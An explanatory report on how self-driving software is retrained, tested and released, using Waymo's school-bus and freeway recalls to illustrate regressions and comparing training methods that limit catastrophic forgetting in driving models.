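# Updating self-driving systems that learn, and showing that an update keeps earlier safe behaviour

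## What changes when a self-driving system is updated?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is on. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs one in its driverless taxis, which have covered more than 200 million miles according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla's FSD (Supervised) also steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, therefore classes it as driver assistance ("Level 2" on the industry's scale), so it is not an ADS. It is still relevant to updates because Tesla builds it around a neural network trained on driving from customers' cars.

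A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers supply examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the intended ones. Companies continue training after the cars enter service, because the cars keep encountering situations that the earlier examples did not cover. Each finished version of the software, with its weights fixed, is a release, and the release now on the road is the deployed version. A new release can fix the fault that prompted it but break something that the deployed version did safely, and the engineers may well miss this because they were focused on the fault.

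### From sensors to steering

The traditional design divides driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception uses measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to identify what surrounds the car. Kalb (2024), in *Principles of Catastrophic Forgetting for Continual Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving*, lists pedestrians, traffic signs, road markings and other vehicles among the things it has to find. Prediction estimates where moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

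In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns sensor data into a driving plan. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, contrasts the older sequence of sensing, planning and acting with a single large model that turns sensor data directly into the control signal. FSD (Supervised) is an end-to-end system, which Tesla describes as a network that imitates good human driving.

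Waymo's system is partly end-to-end. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the system's components pass learned numerical codes to one another, and engineers can train them all together. But the same model also produces explicit lists of objects and a layout of the road, and a separate layer in the car checks each path before the car follows it.

How far a change can spread depends on the system's design. With separate parts, engineers can retrain the pedestrian detector and test it by itself, without changing the planner. The update can still affect how the planner behaves, because its designers tuned it to the old detector's typical errors, and a better detector makes different ones. In an end-to-end network, which has no separate parts, retraining for one situation can alter the response to any other. However, separate parts can be hard to maintain.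 Waymo moved to fewer, larger models because a collection of small specialised ones became unmaintainable as the service grew.

### One update, from log to road

A fleet may keep reacting late to pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. The evidence is in the vehicles' logs, but Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, far more than people can review, so the company uses a separate model, the Critic, to scan the logs and flag poor driving. Motional, another developer, gives its engineers a search engine, and its *Technically Speaking* describes a query for cases in which the car passed a largely hidden object and failed to predict that it was a pedestrian.

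The selected scenes then need labels, which are the correct answers used for training. If a Motional car failed to detect someone, human annotators mark the person in the recording. If the car detected the person but predicted their movement badly, Motional can use a more powerful perception system in the cloud to produce the training data automatically, since the recording also shows what happened next. When a Waymo car makes a poor driving decision, Waymo generates better alternatives and uses them as training examples.

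Engineers then retrain the model in a data centre. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes an early case in which the planner cut across lane boundaries on turns and left the road. The engineers suspected that the training data held too few turns and added more, after which the car stayed in its lane. Better turns do not show whether the rest of the driving has improved or worsened, so tests have to cover more than the original fault. Waymo's engineers also train a smaller "student" network to reproduce the behaviour of their largest models, which are too big to run in a car. Because the student only approximates the improved model, the tests have to cover the student itself.

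Driving software can be tested in open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the system a recording and compare the path it plans with the recorded path; the plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next, whether in simulation or on a road. Waymo considers open-loop simulation insufficient because the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. Closed-loop simulation can have some of the same weakness. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for repeated updates of driving planners, uses two kinds of closed-loop simulation. In one, the simulated car moves as the planner directs while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. In the other, the surrounding vehicles react to the car, but the pedestrians still do not.

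Simulation is usually only the first stage of testing. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries and found broadly the same progression: software simulation, tests with real hardware attached, a closed proving ground, then public roads. Simulation is cheap and can repeat dangerous events as often as needed, but it cannot expose hardware failures or delays. Teams don't follow the order strictly, and they return to earlier stages as the software changes. A developer can also use shadow mode, in which the new software runs on a vehicle without controlling it.

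Someone must then decide whether to release the update, a decision that involves the system's operational design domain (ODD) and its safety case. The ODD is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend the system to drive. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which records United Nations drafting work, defines it similarly. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes Waymo's safety case as a formal explanation of how the company decides that its cars can operate without a human driver.

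According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a safety-relevant software update goes through the same analysis as the first launch. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo reviews each candidate release against twelve criteria, from cybersecurity to behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. For one criterion, reviewers compare predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark and check whether the prediction has worsened since earlier releases. The company's safety board can approve a release with limits, such as allowing light fog but not dense fog, capping the fleet's total mileage, or giving one city fewer miles than another. It can also order a staged rollout, in which a small part of the fleet receives the release first. The paper does not give the numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell how much worse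 a release would have to be on any one criterion before Waymo held it back.

Installation is the least visible step, since the car can download the release over the air. Monitoring then shows whether the predictions hold. Favarò and colleagues describe a field safety team that can suspend some or all of the service. Regulators may also monitor the system. After approving FSD (Supervised), the Dutch authority RDW increased mandatory reporting from yearly to monthly, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The new logs go back to the engineers, who begin the cycle again.

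No published figure gives the length of a full update cycle. *SimCS*, a study of driving vision models by Alfarra, Cai and colleagues, gives once a day as an example of a frequent update, but that is a research assumption. In slides from 2026, Waymo listed a faster training cycle among the key challenges for its machine-learning systems.

### Retraining, on-vehicle learning and ordinary changes

The process just described is post-deployment retraining. Engineers train a deployed network further in a data centre, using newly logged driving, and ship the result as a new release. In on-vehicle learning, by contrast, a vehicle updates its own weights while in service, so two cars that start the day with identical weights could differ by the evening.

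Waymo's more technical posts describe training an improved version, testing it, and deploying it only after a safety review. Companies' language can blur the difference between this process and learning while driving. In *Safe to Deploy*, for example, Waymo calls its system "constantly learning", which might suggest a car that improves as it drives. Neither of Waymo's two posts on AI methods states outright that the weights stay fixed between releases, but the approval procedure makes it very likely. Favarò and colleagues describe the approval of one specified configuration of hardware and software at one point in time, and a car that rewrote its own network would no longer have the approved configuration.

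Tesla's *The Future of Transport* also describes training on driving from a fleet of more than six million vehicles, and mentions over-the-air software updates. By the companies' own accounts, the cars on the road today learn through retraining and release. The case for on-vehicle learning comes from suppliers. Digital Trends' *Could unsupervised A.I. enable autonomous cars to learn as they go?* reports that Cortica, an Israeli company, and the chipmaker Renesas were promoting a system to help cars learn on their own. This is a product proposal, not evidence that any ADS on public roads works this way.

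Many updates involve no learning. Programmers rewrite ordinary code, and mapmakers correct maps. Waymo continuously updates its detailed maps and uses them as an input alongside the sensors. A changed map can therefore change how the car drives even when no model weights change.

### How an update loses a behaviour

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier ability when engineers train a neural network only on new data. Alfarra and colleagues found forgetting in a vision model trained on street scenes from one country after another, even though the object categories stayed the same.

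A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that a car brakes in proportion to a score, where 1 means full braking:

score = w₁ × "object in lane" + w₂ × "is a pedestrian"

Each feature is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the deployed weights are (0.5, 0.5). A pedestrian in the lane has features (1, 1) and correctly scores 1. A drifting plastic bag has features (1, 0) and scores 0.5, so the car brakes at half force. The engineers want the bag to score 0, and they train only on the bag.

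The usual training rule changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. For the bag, the input to w₂ is 0, so only w₁ changes, falling from 0.5 to 0. The new weights are (0, 0.5). The bag, which is the only example in the training set, now gets the correct score of 0. The pedestrian scores 0 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as the bag scored before the update.

Training on both examples together would have given the model both behaviours. The bag requires w₁ = 0 and the pedestrian requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, so training would have led to the weights (0, 1), which give the bag 0 and the pedestrian 1. The model lost one behaviour because the engineers trained it on the other alone. Keeping old examples in the training set is one of several remedies. In a real network, the loss is much harder to foresee. The two planners that Li and colleagues tested have about two million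 and six million weights, and nobody can read off which weights each behaviour depends on.

Forgetting is one kind of regression, which is any behaviour that was acceptable in the deployed version and is worse in the update, whatever the cause. With the original weights, the pedestrian scores 1. If a programmer halves every score to give passengers a smoother ride, the pedestrian's score drops to 0.5 even though no weight has changed. A map error that puts the pedestrian outside the lane changes the features to (0, 1), and the score is again 0.5. A model without the second feature gives the bag and the pedestrian the same score whatever its weight, so training on both at once can only settle on a compromise of 0.5 for each. Old examples would not help in that case, because the model cannot represent both behaviours.

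Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the distinction matters in driving models too. They trained planners on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes, one group after another. In twelve such series with a planner named PlanTF, the average loss in performance against the deployed version was already present just after the planner trained on each group, and training on later groups added no detectable further loss. Forgetting alone would not explain this, because a planner that only forgot should do well on a group just after training on it and get worse later. A mismatch in the data probably contributed. The training scenes for the group meant to cover pick-ups and drop-offs all came from car parks, while most of the test scenes did not.

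The causes are not fully separated. Training on all the groups together recovered much of the loss, so some of the damage probably came from learning the groups one at a time. Even with joint training, the planner did not beat the deployed version's closed-loop score.

Testers can find regressions, whatever their cause, by running both versions on the same cases. A pass-to-fail case, also called a "negative flip" in research papers, is one that the deployed version passes and the update fails. In one of the series with the second planner, the deployed version passed 48 of 56 simulated scenarios. After the updates, its average driving score rose from 0.823 to 0.832, a difference well within chance, and it passed three scenarios that it had failed before. It also failed one that it had passed before, which neither the higher average nor the net gain of two scenarios would have revealed.

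## What have real updates broken or failed to fix?

Most of the public evidence about bad updates comes from recalls. In the United States, a company must report a safety defect in its vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if it can fix the defect over the air. The cases fall into three kinds: updates that break something that worked, fixes that only partly correct the fault that prompted them, and new areas or abilities that expose a fault that had caused no trouble before. A case can belong to more than one kind, and the public documents often omit the information an outsider would need to classify it.

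### Updates that broke something

An early example is Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3, a version of its driver-assistance software from October 2021. Tesla withdrew it soon after release because some cars gave false collision warnings and braked for no reason, and then issued a recall. Tesla traced the fault to a breakdown in communication between two chips in the car's computer, so the regression was not caused by a network losing earlier behaviour during training.

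Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 is a clearer case for a driverless system. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until the bus has finished. After the release, Waymo's cars began to stop and then set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses, and this feature had not caused the problem before August. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classed the car as blocking the school bus it had stopped for, and drove on to get out of the way.

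When Waymo's engineers changed the prediction component, an older rule in another part of the system began to misfire. Testing the prediction component alone might well have missed this. Waymo did not disclose whether the change involved a retrained network, a new type of network or ordinary code, so although the regression is documented, nobody outside the company can tell whether forgetting contributed to it.

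The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past its extended stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known event. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule on 30 October. The staged rollout began on 5 November and ended on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations from 25 September to 14 November to the fault and reported no collisions.

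These events were rare per mile. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. Twelve citations in roughly seven weeks is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a million-mile trial of the August release could easily have ended without a citation. The rate of violations was higher, because some violations, including the first, led to no citation.

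### The school-bus fix that did not end the violations

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December 2025. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The fix was meant to stop the system from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. The release also included other improvements to driving around school buses. Waymo said it considered the fixes sufficient and would not suspend service near schools, despite a request from the Texas authorities, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

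The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. Its lawyer told Waymo in a memo of 20 November, quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that five violations had occurred since the company's letter of 5 November. The lawyer demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused. Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout began on 5 November and took twelve days, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. But the rollout cannot explain the later violations. The district knew of 20 violations by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and of 24 by the middle of January.

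The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of these later cases. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers approached a school bus picking up students in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

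Nothing in that account suggests that the August fault had survived, since the car stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. The fix did not prevent the violation because it removed only one of the causes of driving on. Other causes may have been present from the start. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) counts 25 violations recorded by schools in Austin and Atlanta, while Waymo tied 12 citations to the August release. Some of the other violations may not have been ticketed.

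On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not concluded that the fix failed.

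Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the reply but could not verify it. Citations are also a narrower measure than incidents, since a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a ticket. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports Waymo's more general argument that the recall process does not suit software that improves continuously.

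NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The August release had been on most of the fleet for only about two months when the rollout of the fix ended, whereas the period after the fix could be nearly a year long, depending on when NHTSA stopped counting. Even if the fix halved the weekly rate of violations, most of them could still have happened after it. Checking this requires the number of incidents and the miles driven in each period, but NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential.

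Austin's figures do not settle it. The letter that prompted questions from Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, listed 19 violations and appears to be the November memo. If it is, at most ten of the 24 violations known by mid-January happened after 5 November. NHTSA's majority must then rest partly on later reports or on reports from elsewhere, and Wilson is wrong to place all 19 after the update.

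The school-bus case is thus both a regression and an incomplete fix, if the fix was meant to stop the cars passing school buses. If it was meant only to remove the fault introduced in August, it may have worked.

### Faults exposed by freeway driving

Waymo was the first company in the US to offer the public fully driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. In Phoenix, one of its cars on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

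In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. The second possibility resembles the school-bus fault, in which the sensible aim of not blocking a bus overrode a more important one. Waymo's remedy included better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for staying out of them, and lower speed when the system detects that the car may be in one. Waymo began the update on 16 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

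The dates of the affected software suggest that freeway driving, a new ability, exposed an existing fault. The school-bus recall covers software from one release in August 2025 to another in November. The freeway recall covers software going back to March 2022, so Waymo did not trace that problem to a recent change. City driving would rarely, if ever, have revealed it. Waymo did not say whether earlier versions handled freeway construction correctly in testing, so a regression during those four years remains possible.

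Closed-lane incidents continued after the June remedy. Waymo's later recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide.

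The fault may have returned for at least three reasons. The June fix may never have covered the situations that the cars encountered in the autumn. A later release may have weakened the fix, which would make this a regression too. Or the cars may have driven more freeway miles and encountered more closures. The recall documents list no incidents between the return to freeways in June and 1 October. This could be because a later software change brought the fault back, or because Waymo's review covered only incidents from 1 October onwards.

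News reports disagree about the size and timing of these recalls, partly because Waymo filed several in one year.

| Waymo recall | Date filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Software, fully installed by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy still in development at filing |
| Freeway construction zones | 17 June 2026, amended 2 July | 3,871 | Software, fully installed by 29 June 2026 |
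| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy still in development |
| Manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Software, fully installed by 6 November 2026 |

Waymo's safety board decided on the construction-zone recall on 8 June, but the company filed the details on 17 June and added the finished remedy on 2 July, so reports use all three dates. Waymo filed the two November recalls on a Thursday and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The incident register The Machine Record notes one report that the November recalls cover 3,871 vehicles, but that is the June figure, which counted only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving. Rivers gives 4,488 for the November recalls, covering the fifth and sixth generations.

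The other two recalls in the table are harder to classify. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside detected water that it might not be able to cross on a 40 mph road, slowed, but drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) again dates the affected software back to March 2022, which suggests a long-standing gap that unusual weather exposed. Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from high-risk places and times. About two weeks after the recall, it suspended some service because of flooding (SFist, 2026), so those limits had not been enough by themselves.

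The manual-traffic recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Neither Rivers nor Claims Journal reports whether an earlier release would have handled the scene correctly, so the failure could be a regression or a long-standing weakness.

### What the filings leave out

A recall report does not have to disclose whether a neural network forgot something. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it empty in the school-bus, flooding and construction-zone reports. Its description of the school-bus defect is unusually detailed, naming the release and the part that changed. To identify forgetting, though, an engineer would also need to know which data the new network was trained on and whether the old network passed the same cases. Waymo has published neither for any of these recalls.

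The published cases are not a representative sample of updates either. School-bus violations are unusually easy for outsiders to spot. The bus in the January case had cameras for recording vehicles that pass its stop arms, and the district keeps its own count. If an update made a car leave slightly less room when passing cyclists, there would be no similar record outside the company. Recall filings also omit regressions that engineers catch before release and those that a company judges too minor to be a safety defect. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, so the decision involved judgement as well as a count of incidents.

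The filings also omit the number of releases that caused no problems, so nobody outside Waymo can work out what share of its updates cause a regression, or whether that share is rising or falling.

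## How much do driving models forget, and which training methods prevent it?

Outsiders cannot retrain Waymo's or Tesla's networks, so the evidence on forgetting comes from smaller models and public driving data. In most experiments, researchers train a model on one set of scenes, continue training it on a second set without the first, and then test it on the first set again. Performance on the first set often drops by a large amount, but a company may be able to avoid this because it can keep the old data and include it in later training.

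### How much the models lose

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2C*, trained a network to predict where a vehicle would be three seconds later. The network proposes six positions for each vehicle. A position counts as a miss if it is off by more than 1 metre to the side, or by more than 1 to 2 metres forward or back, depending on the vehicle's speed. The network trained on one location at a time. Just after it had trained on an American intersection without traffic lights, its miss rate there was 21.64%. That rate rose to 28.51% after the network trained on an American roundabout, and to 50.4% after it trained on a Chinese roundabout.

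The starting miss rate was already high compared with the 6.31% average for a network trained on five locations together, even though that network also went through the data only once. The intersection result may therefore show an insufficiently trained network getting worse, and no developer would have released such a network. Still, the loss also occurred at other locations. In sequences of five to eight locations, the miss rate on earlier locations rose by an average of 16 to 31 percentage points.

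Training on bad weather has a similar effect on perception. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker, 2025) studied networks that label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), measures how well the labelled areas overlap the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. A network trained on clear daytime images scored 61.53 on them. After further training on night, snow, rain and fog, its score on the clear daytime images fell to 41.60.

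They also ran a longer sequence in a simulator, with clear days, night, fog, rain and overcast skies. A network trained only on night scenes scored 77.77 at night, while one trained on all five conditions in turn ended at 29.48. The second network lost only about 9 points on clear days, probably because the fog, rain and overcast scenes were all in daylight and so helped it retain what it had learned about clear days, but not about night.

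Some newer driving systems build on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. In *VLM-Assisted Continual learning for Visual Question Answering in Self-Driving*, Lin, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained one of these models on four kinds of question in turn, covering perception, prediction, planning and behaviour. It scored 25.75 on BLEU-4, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, while a model trained on all four kinds together scored 49.58. The gap shows clear forgetting, but BLEU-4 doesn't measure safety, because a dangerous answer can share most of its words with a safe one.

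A driving model can start forgetting before its first release, because developers usually build it by fine-tuning a general model, which means continuing that model's training on driving data. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, describe a driving model that overlooked kerbs and rocks that the general model had recognised, and then planned an unsafe path. They built a test of 1,000 rare scenes and found substantial forgetting across a range of driving models. Models trained on data from several sources forgot less than models trained on the same amount from one source. One weakness of the test is that a Qwen model drafted the reference answers, which people then corrected, and another Qwen model graded the results.

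*Severity of Catastrophic Forgetting in Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Witte, Schuster and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported the same problem in object detection, with relative losses of up to 27% on earlier conditions after detectors trained on new weather, road types or times of day. The order of training mattered a great deal, and scores on earlier types of scene rose when the most common type came last. Training on new object classes caused far larger losses. After a nine-class detector was trained on images with only pedestrians labelled, its precision on all nine classes, including cars, was zero.

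Kalb later traced where in the network forgetting happens. New weather or a new country mostly disturbs the early layers, which respond to simple features such as colour, while new classes mostly disturb the layers near the output. Broader initial training, randomly altered copies of the images and a different way of normalising the network's signals together cut forgetting across conditions by about 20 mIoU points, without any old data. A developer has to adopt most of these measures before the first release.

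### What each training method does

The braking model from earlier shows how the remedies differ. Its weights start at (0.5, 0.5), and the engineers want to lower the plastic bag's score from 0.5 to 0 while keeping the pedestrian's at 1. Training on the bag alone cut the pedestrian's score to 0.5.

**Retraining on all data** means adding the new examples to all the existing ones and training on the shuffled mixture. In the earlier example, this gives the pedestrian 1 and the bag 0. Real networks also do well this way. Muralidhara and colleagues' network trained on all the data beat a separate specialist network in each of the five simulated conditions.

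**Replay.** Here the engineers store a sample of old examples and mix them into the training on new ones. One stored pedestrian is enough for the braking model to reach 1 and 0. H2C keeps two stores: one favours examples that differ from those already in it, and the other gives every past example an equal chance of selection. At each step, training reduces three errors:

- the error on the new example
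- the error on the stored examples
- the difference between the network's present output for a stored example and its output when it first met that example.

With H2C, the miss rate at the intersection rose by 0.96 percentage points after training on the two roundabouts. Without H2C, it rose by 28.76 points. Across the four sequences of locations, H2C reduced the average rise in the miss rate by 22.71 percentage points. Lin, Li and colleagues also report that it reduced the growth in position error by an average of 5.26 metres, but that figure is the sum of the reductions for the four sequences in their table. The average is about 1.3 metres.

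H2C beat training on all the data together in three of the four sequences. But the network trained on all the data passed through it only once, while H2C reused its stored examples repeatedly, so this result does not show that replay is better than full retraining. It is also unclear how much data H2C stored, because the paper gives the size as 2,000 examples (0.8% of the data) in one place and 2,000 batches of eight examples (about 6%) in another.

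Replay can fail if engineers store the wrong data. In the H2C experiments, an older method called DER stored random examples and trained the network to repeat its original outputs for them. The miss rate at the intersection rose by 37.57 points, more than with no protection. Lin, Li and colleagues blame the random selection, which gave the intersection only half as much storage as the first roundabout. DER may also have preserved early mistakes, because it recorded the network's outputs while the network was still learning. Muralidhara and colleagues replayed artificial images labelled by the old network, and the daytime score fell to 29.94, well below the unprotected network's 41.60. Some of the images were unrealistic and their labels were wrong.

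With real examples and reasonable settings, though, replay is hard to beat. In the question-answering experiment, replay alone scored 55.80, compared with 53.29 for DER and 55.33 for Lin, Qi and colleagues' combination of replay, distillation and a third technique. The combined method scored 52.00 with a store of 1,000 examples and 56.52 with 8,000.

**Weight penalties.** Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets engineers update a network without mixing in old examples. Before the update, they use the old data to estimate how much a small change in each weight would alter the network's output. They then make it costly to change the important weights. Chen, Tiu and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning for Adaptable Car-Following in Dynamic Traffic Environments*, write the quantity that training minimises as:

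L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new data, wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the braking model, both weights affect the pedestrian equally, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 1 and half the squared score as the bag's error, training minimises:

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The minimum is at (0.25, 0.5), where the pedestrian scores 0.75 and the bag 0.25. A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because with λ = 9 the pedestrian scores 0.95 but the bag scores 0.45. The right answer requires w₂ to rise as w₁ falls, and this penalty treats each weight separately. A penalty that also accounted for the combined effect of each pair of weights would give the right answer here. But for PlanTF, the smaller of the two planners that Li and colleagues tested, the full table of pairs would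 have about four trillion entries.

The published gains from EWC may overstate its effect. Chen and colleagues trained a model to follow the car in front, first in fast traffic, then at medium speeds, then in slow traffic. Its squared error in spacing on fast traffic grew from 23.01 to 81.35 without EWC and from 3.01 to 8.02 with it. But the EWC model was already far better after the first stage, when there was no earlier learning to protect, so something other than EWC must explain most of the gap. Although the spacing error of the model without EWC grew, its collision rate in fast traffic fell from 0.19% to zero.

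**Distillation.** The old network acts as a teacher: training rewards the new network for matching the old one's outputs as well as for getting the new examples right. Lin, Qi and colleagues combine the two as:

L = α × (difference from the old network) + (1 − α) × (error on the correct answer)

The result depends on which examples the engineers can run through both networks. If they have only the picture of the bag, the old network's output for it is 0.5 and the correct answer is 0. When training weights these two targets equally, the new network outputs 0.25 for the bag and 0.75 for the pedestrian, as with EWC. If the engineers also kept a picture of the pedestrian, even an unlabelled one, they can use the old network's output of 1 as its target. Training can then reach the correct outputs, 1 for the pedestrian and 0 for the bag.

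Distillation without old examples did poorly in both perception and language. Muralidhara and colleagues tested one such method, which scored 37.62 on clear days and 36.24 in bad weather, so it neither kept the old skill nor learned the new one. Another method, learning without forgetting, scored 34.08 on the driving questions. That comparison is less certain because Lin, Qi and colleagues report almost the same scores on all four measures for one setting of their own method, which suggests a copying error.

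**Gradient projection** removes from each training step any change to the weights that would alter an old output. The pedestrian's score changes when the weights move in the direction (1, 1). Training on the bag would move them in the direction (−1, 0). Removing the part along (1, 1) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), so w₁ falls and w₂ rises by the same amount. The pedestrian's score stays at 1, and the bag's score reaches 0 when the weights are (0, 1).

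The engineers need to keep only the protected directions, not the old images. But protecting more directions can leave the network too few permitted changes to learn something new. If the engineers also protect a pedestrian outside the lane, with features (0, 1), no permitted change remains and the bag's score stays at 0.5. Protection can also be incomplete. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, about 10% of the update to one part of the network still fell in the protected directions, because the training algorithm rescales each step after the projection.

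A looser version, A-GEM, stores old examples and changes an update only when it would raise the average error on them. It cut the average miss rate in the five-location sequence from 29.39% to 7.42%, compared with 3.66% for H2C. Because the rule applies to an average, one old case can still get worse if another improves.

**Adapters and added experts.** An adapter is a small trainable module added to a network whose other weights stay frozen. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a common type called LoRA might train 32,000 numbers instead of a million. An adapter that is always on can still change old behaviour, even though the old weights are frozen. In the braking model, an adapter trained on the bag learns to subtract 0.5 from the score of anything in the lane, so the pedestrian's score drops to 0.5 again. Mao and colleagues found that LoRA reduced forgetting in driving language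 models but also left them worse at the driving tasks than they could have been.

The alternative is to switch between the old network and the new module. If a router sends bags to the new module and pedestrians to the old network, both get the right score. Muralidhara and colleagues trained a separate segmentation network for each driving condition, plus a tiny network that learns to reconstruct images of that condition. Each new image goes to the segmentation network for the condition whose tiny network reconstructs it best. This prevented forgetting completely in the test with real images, where the router chose correctly every time. With the five simulated conditions, it chose correctly only 77% of the time, although most mistakes did little harm because they confused similar conditions. Every added condition requires two more networks, and combinations such as snow at night make the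 number grow faster.

**Penalising pass-to-fail cases.** Engineers can also add a penalty to the training objective for old examples that change from a pass to a fail. If a pedestrian passes with a score of 0.9 or more, they keep that example in training and add a large penalty if its score falls below 0.9. Training can then bring the bag's score to 0 while the pedestrian's stays at 0.9 or above. Ordinary replay penalises every error on an old example, while this method concentrates on errors that turn a pass into a fail.

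*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2023) describes a case of this kind at Fujitsu. The engineers changed the training objective and suppressed regressions for one class of car images, in a network meant for security uses rather than driving. This penalty in the training objective makes the listed regressions less likely but, unlike methods that come with a proof, does not rule them out. It also does not protect cases that nobody listed.

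| Method | Pedestrian (target 1) | Bag (target 0) | What the developer must keep | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.5 | 0 | Nothing | Training on the new data |
| All data | 1 | 0 | All old data | A full training run |
| Replay | 1 | 0 | Some old examples | 19% more examples processed in Li and colleagues' main runs |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Old weights and their importance | Two extra numbers per weight |
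| Distillation on new examples | 0.75 | 0.25 | Old network | Each example also goes through the old network |
| Gradient projection | 1 | 0 | Protected directions | 74 to 80 kB for Li and colleagues' planners, plus the work of finding the directions |
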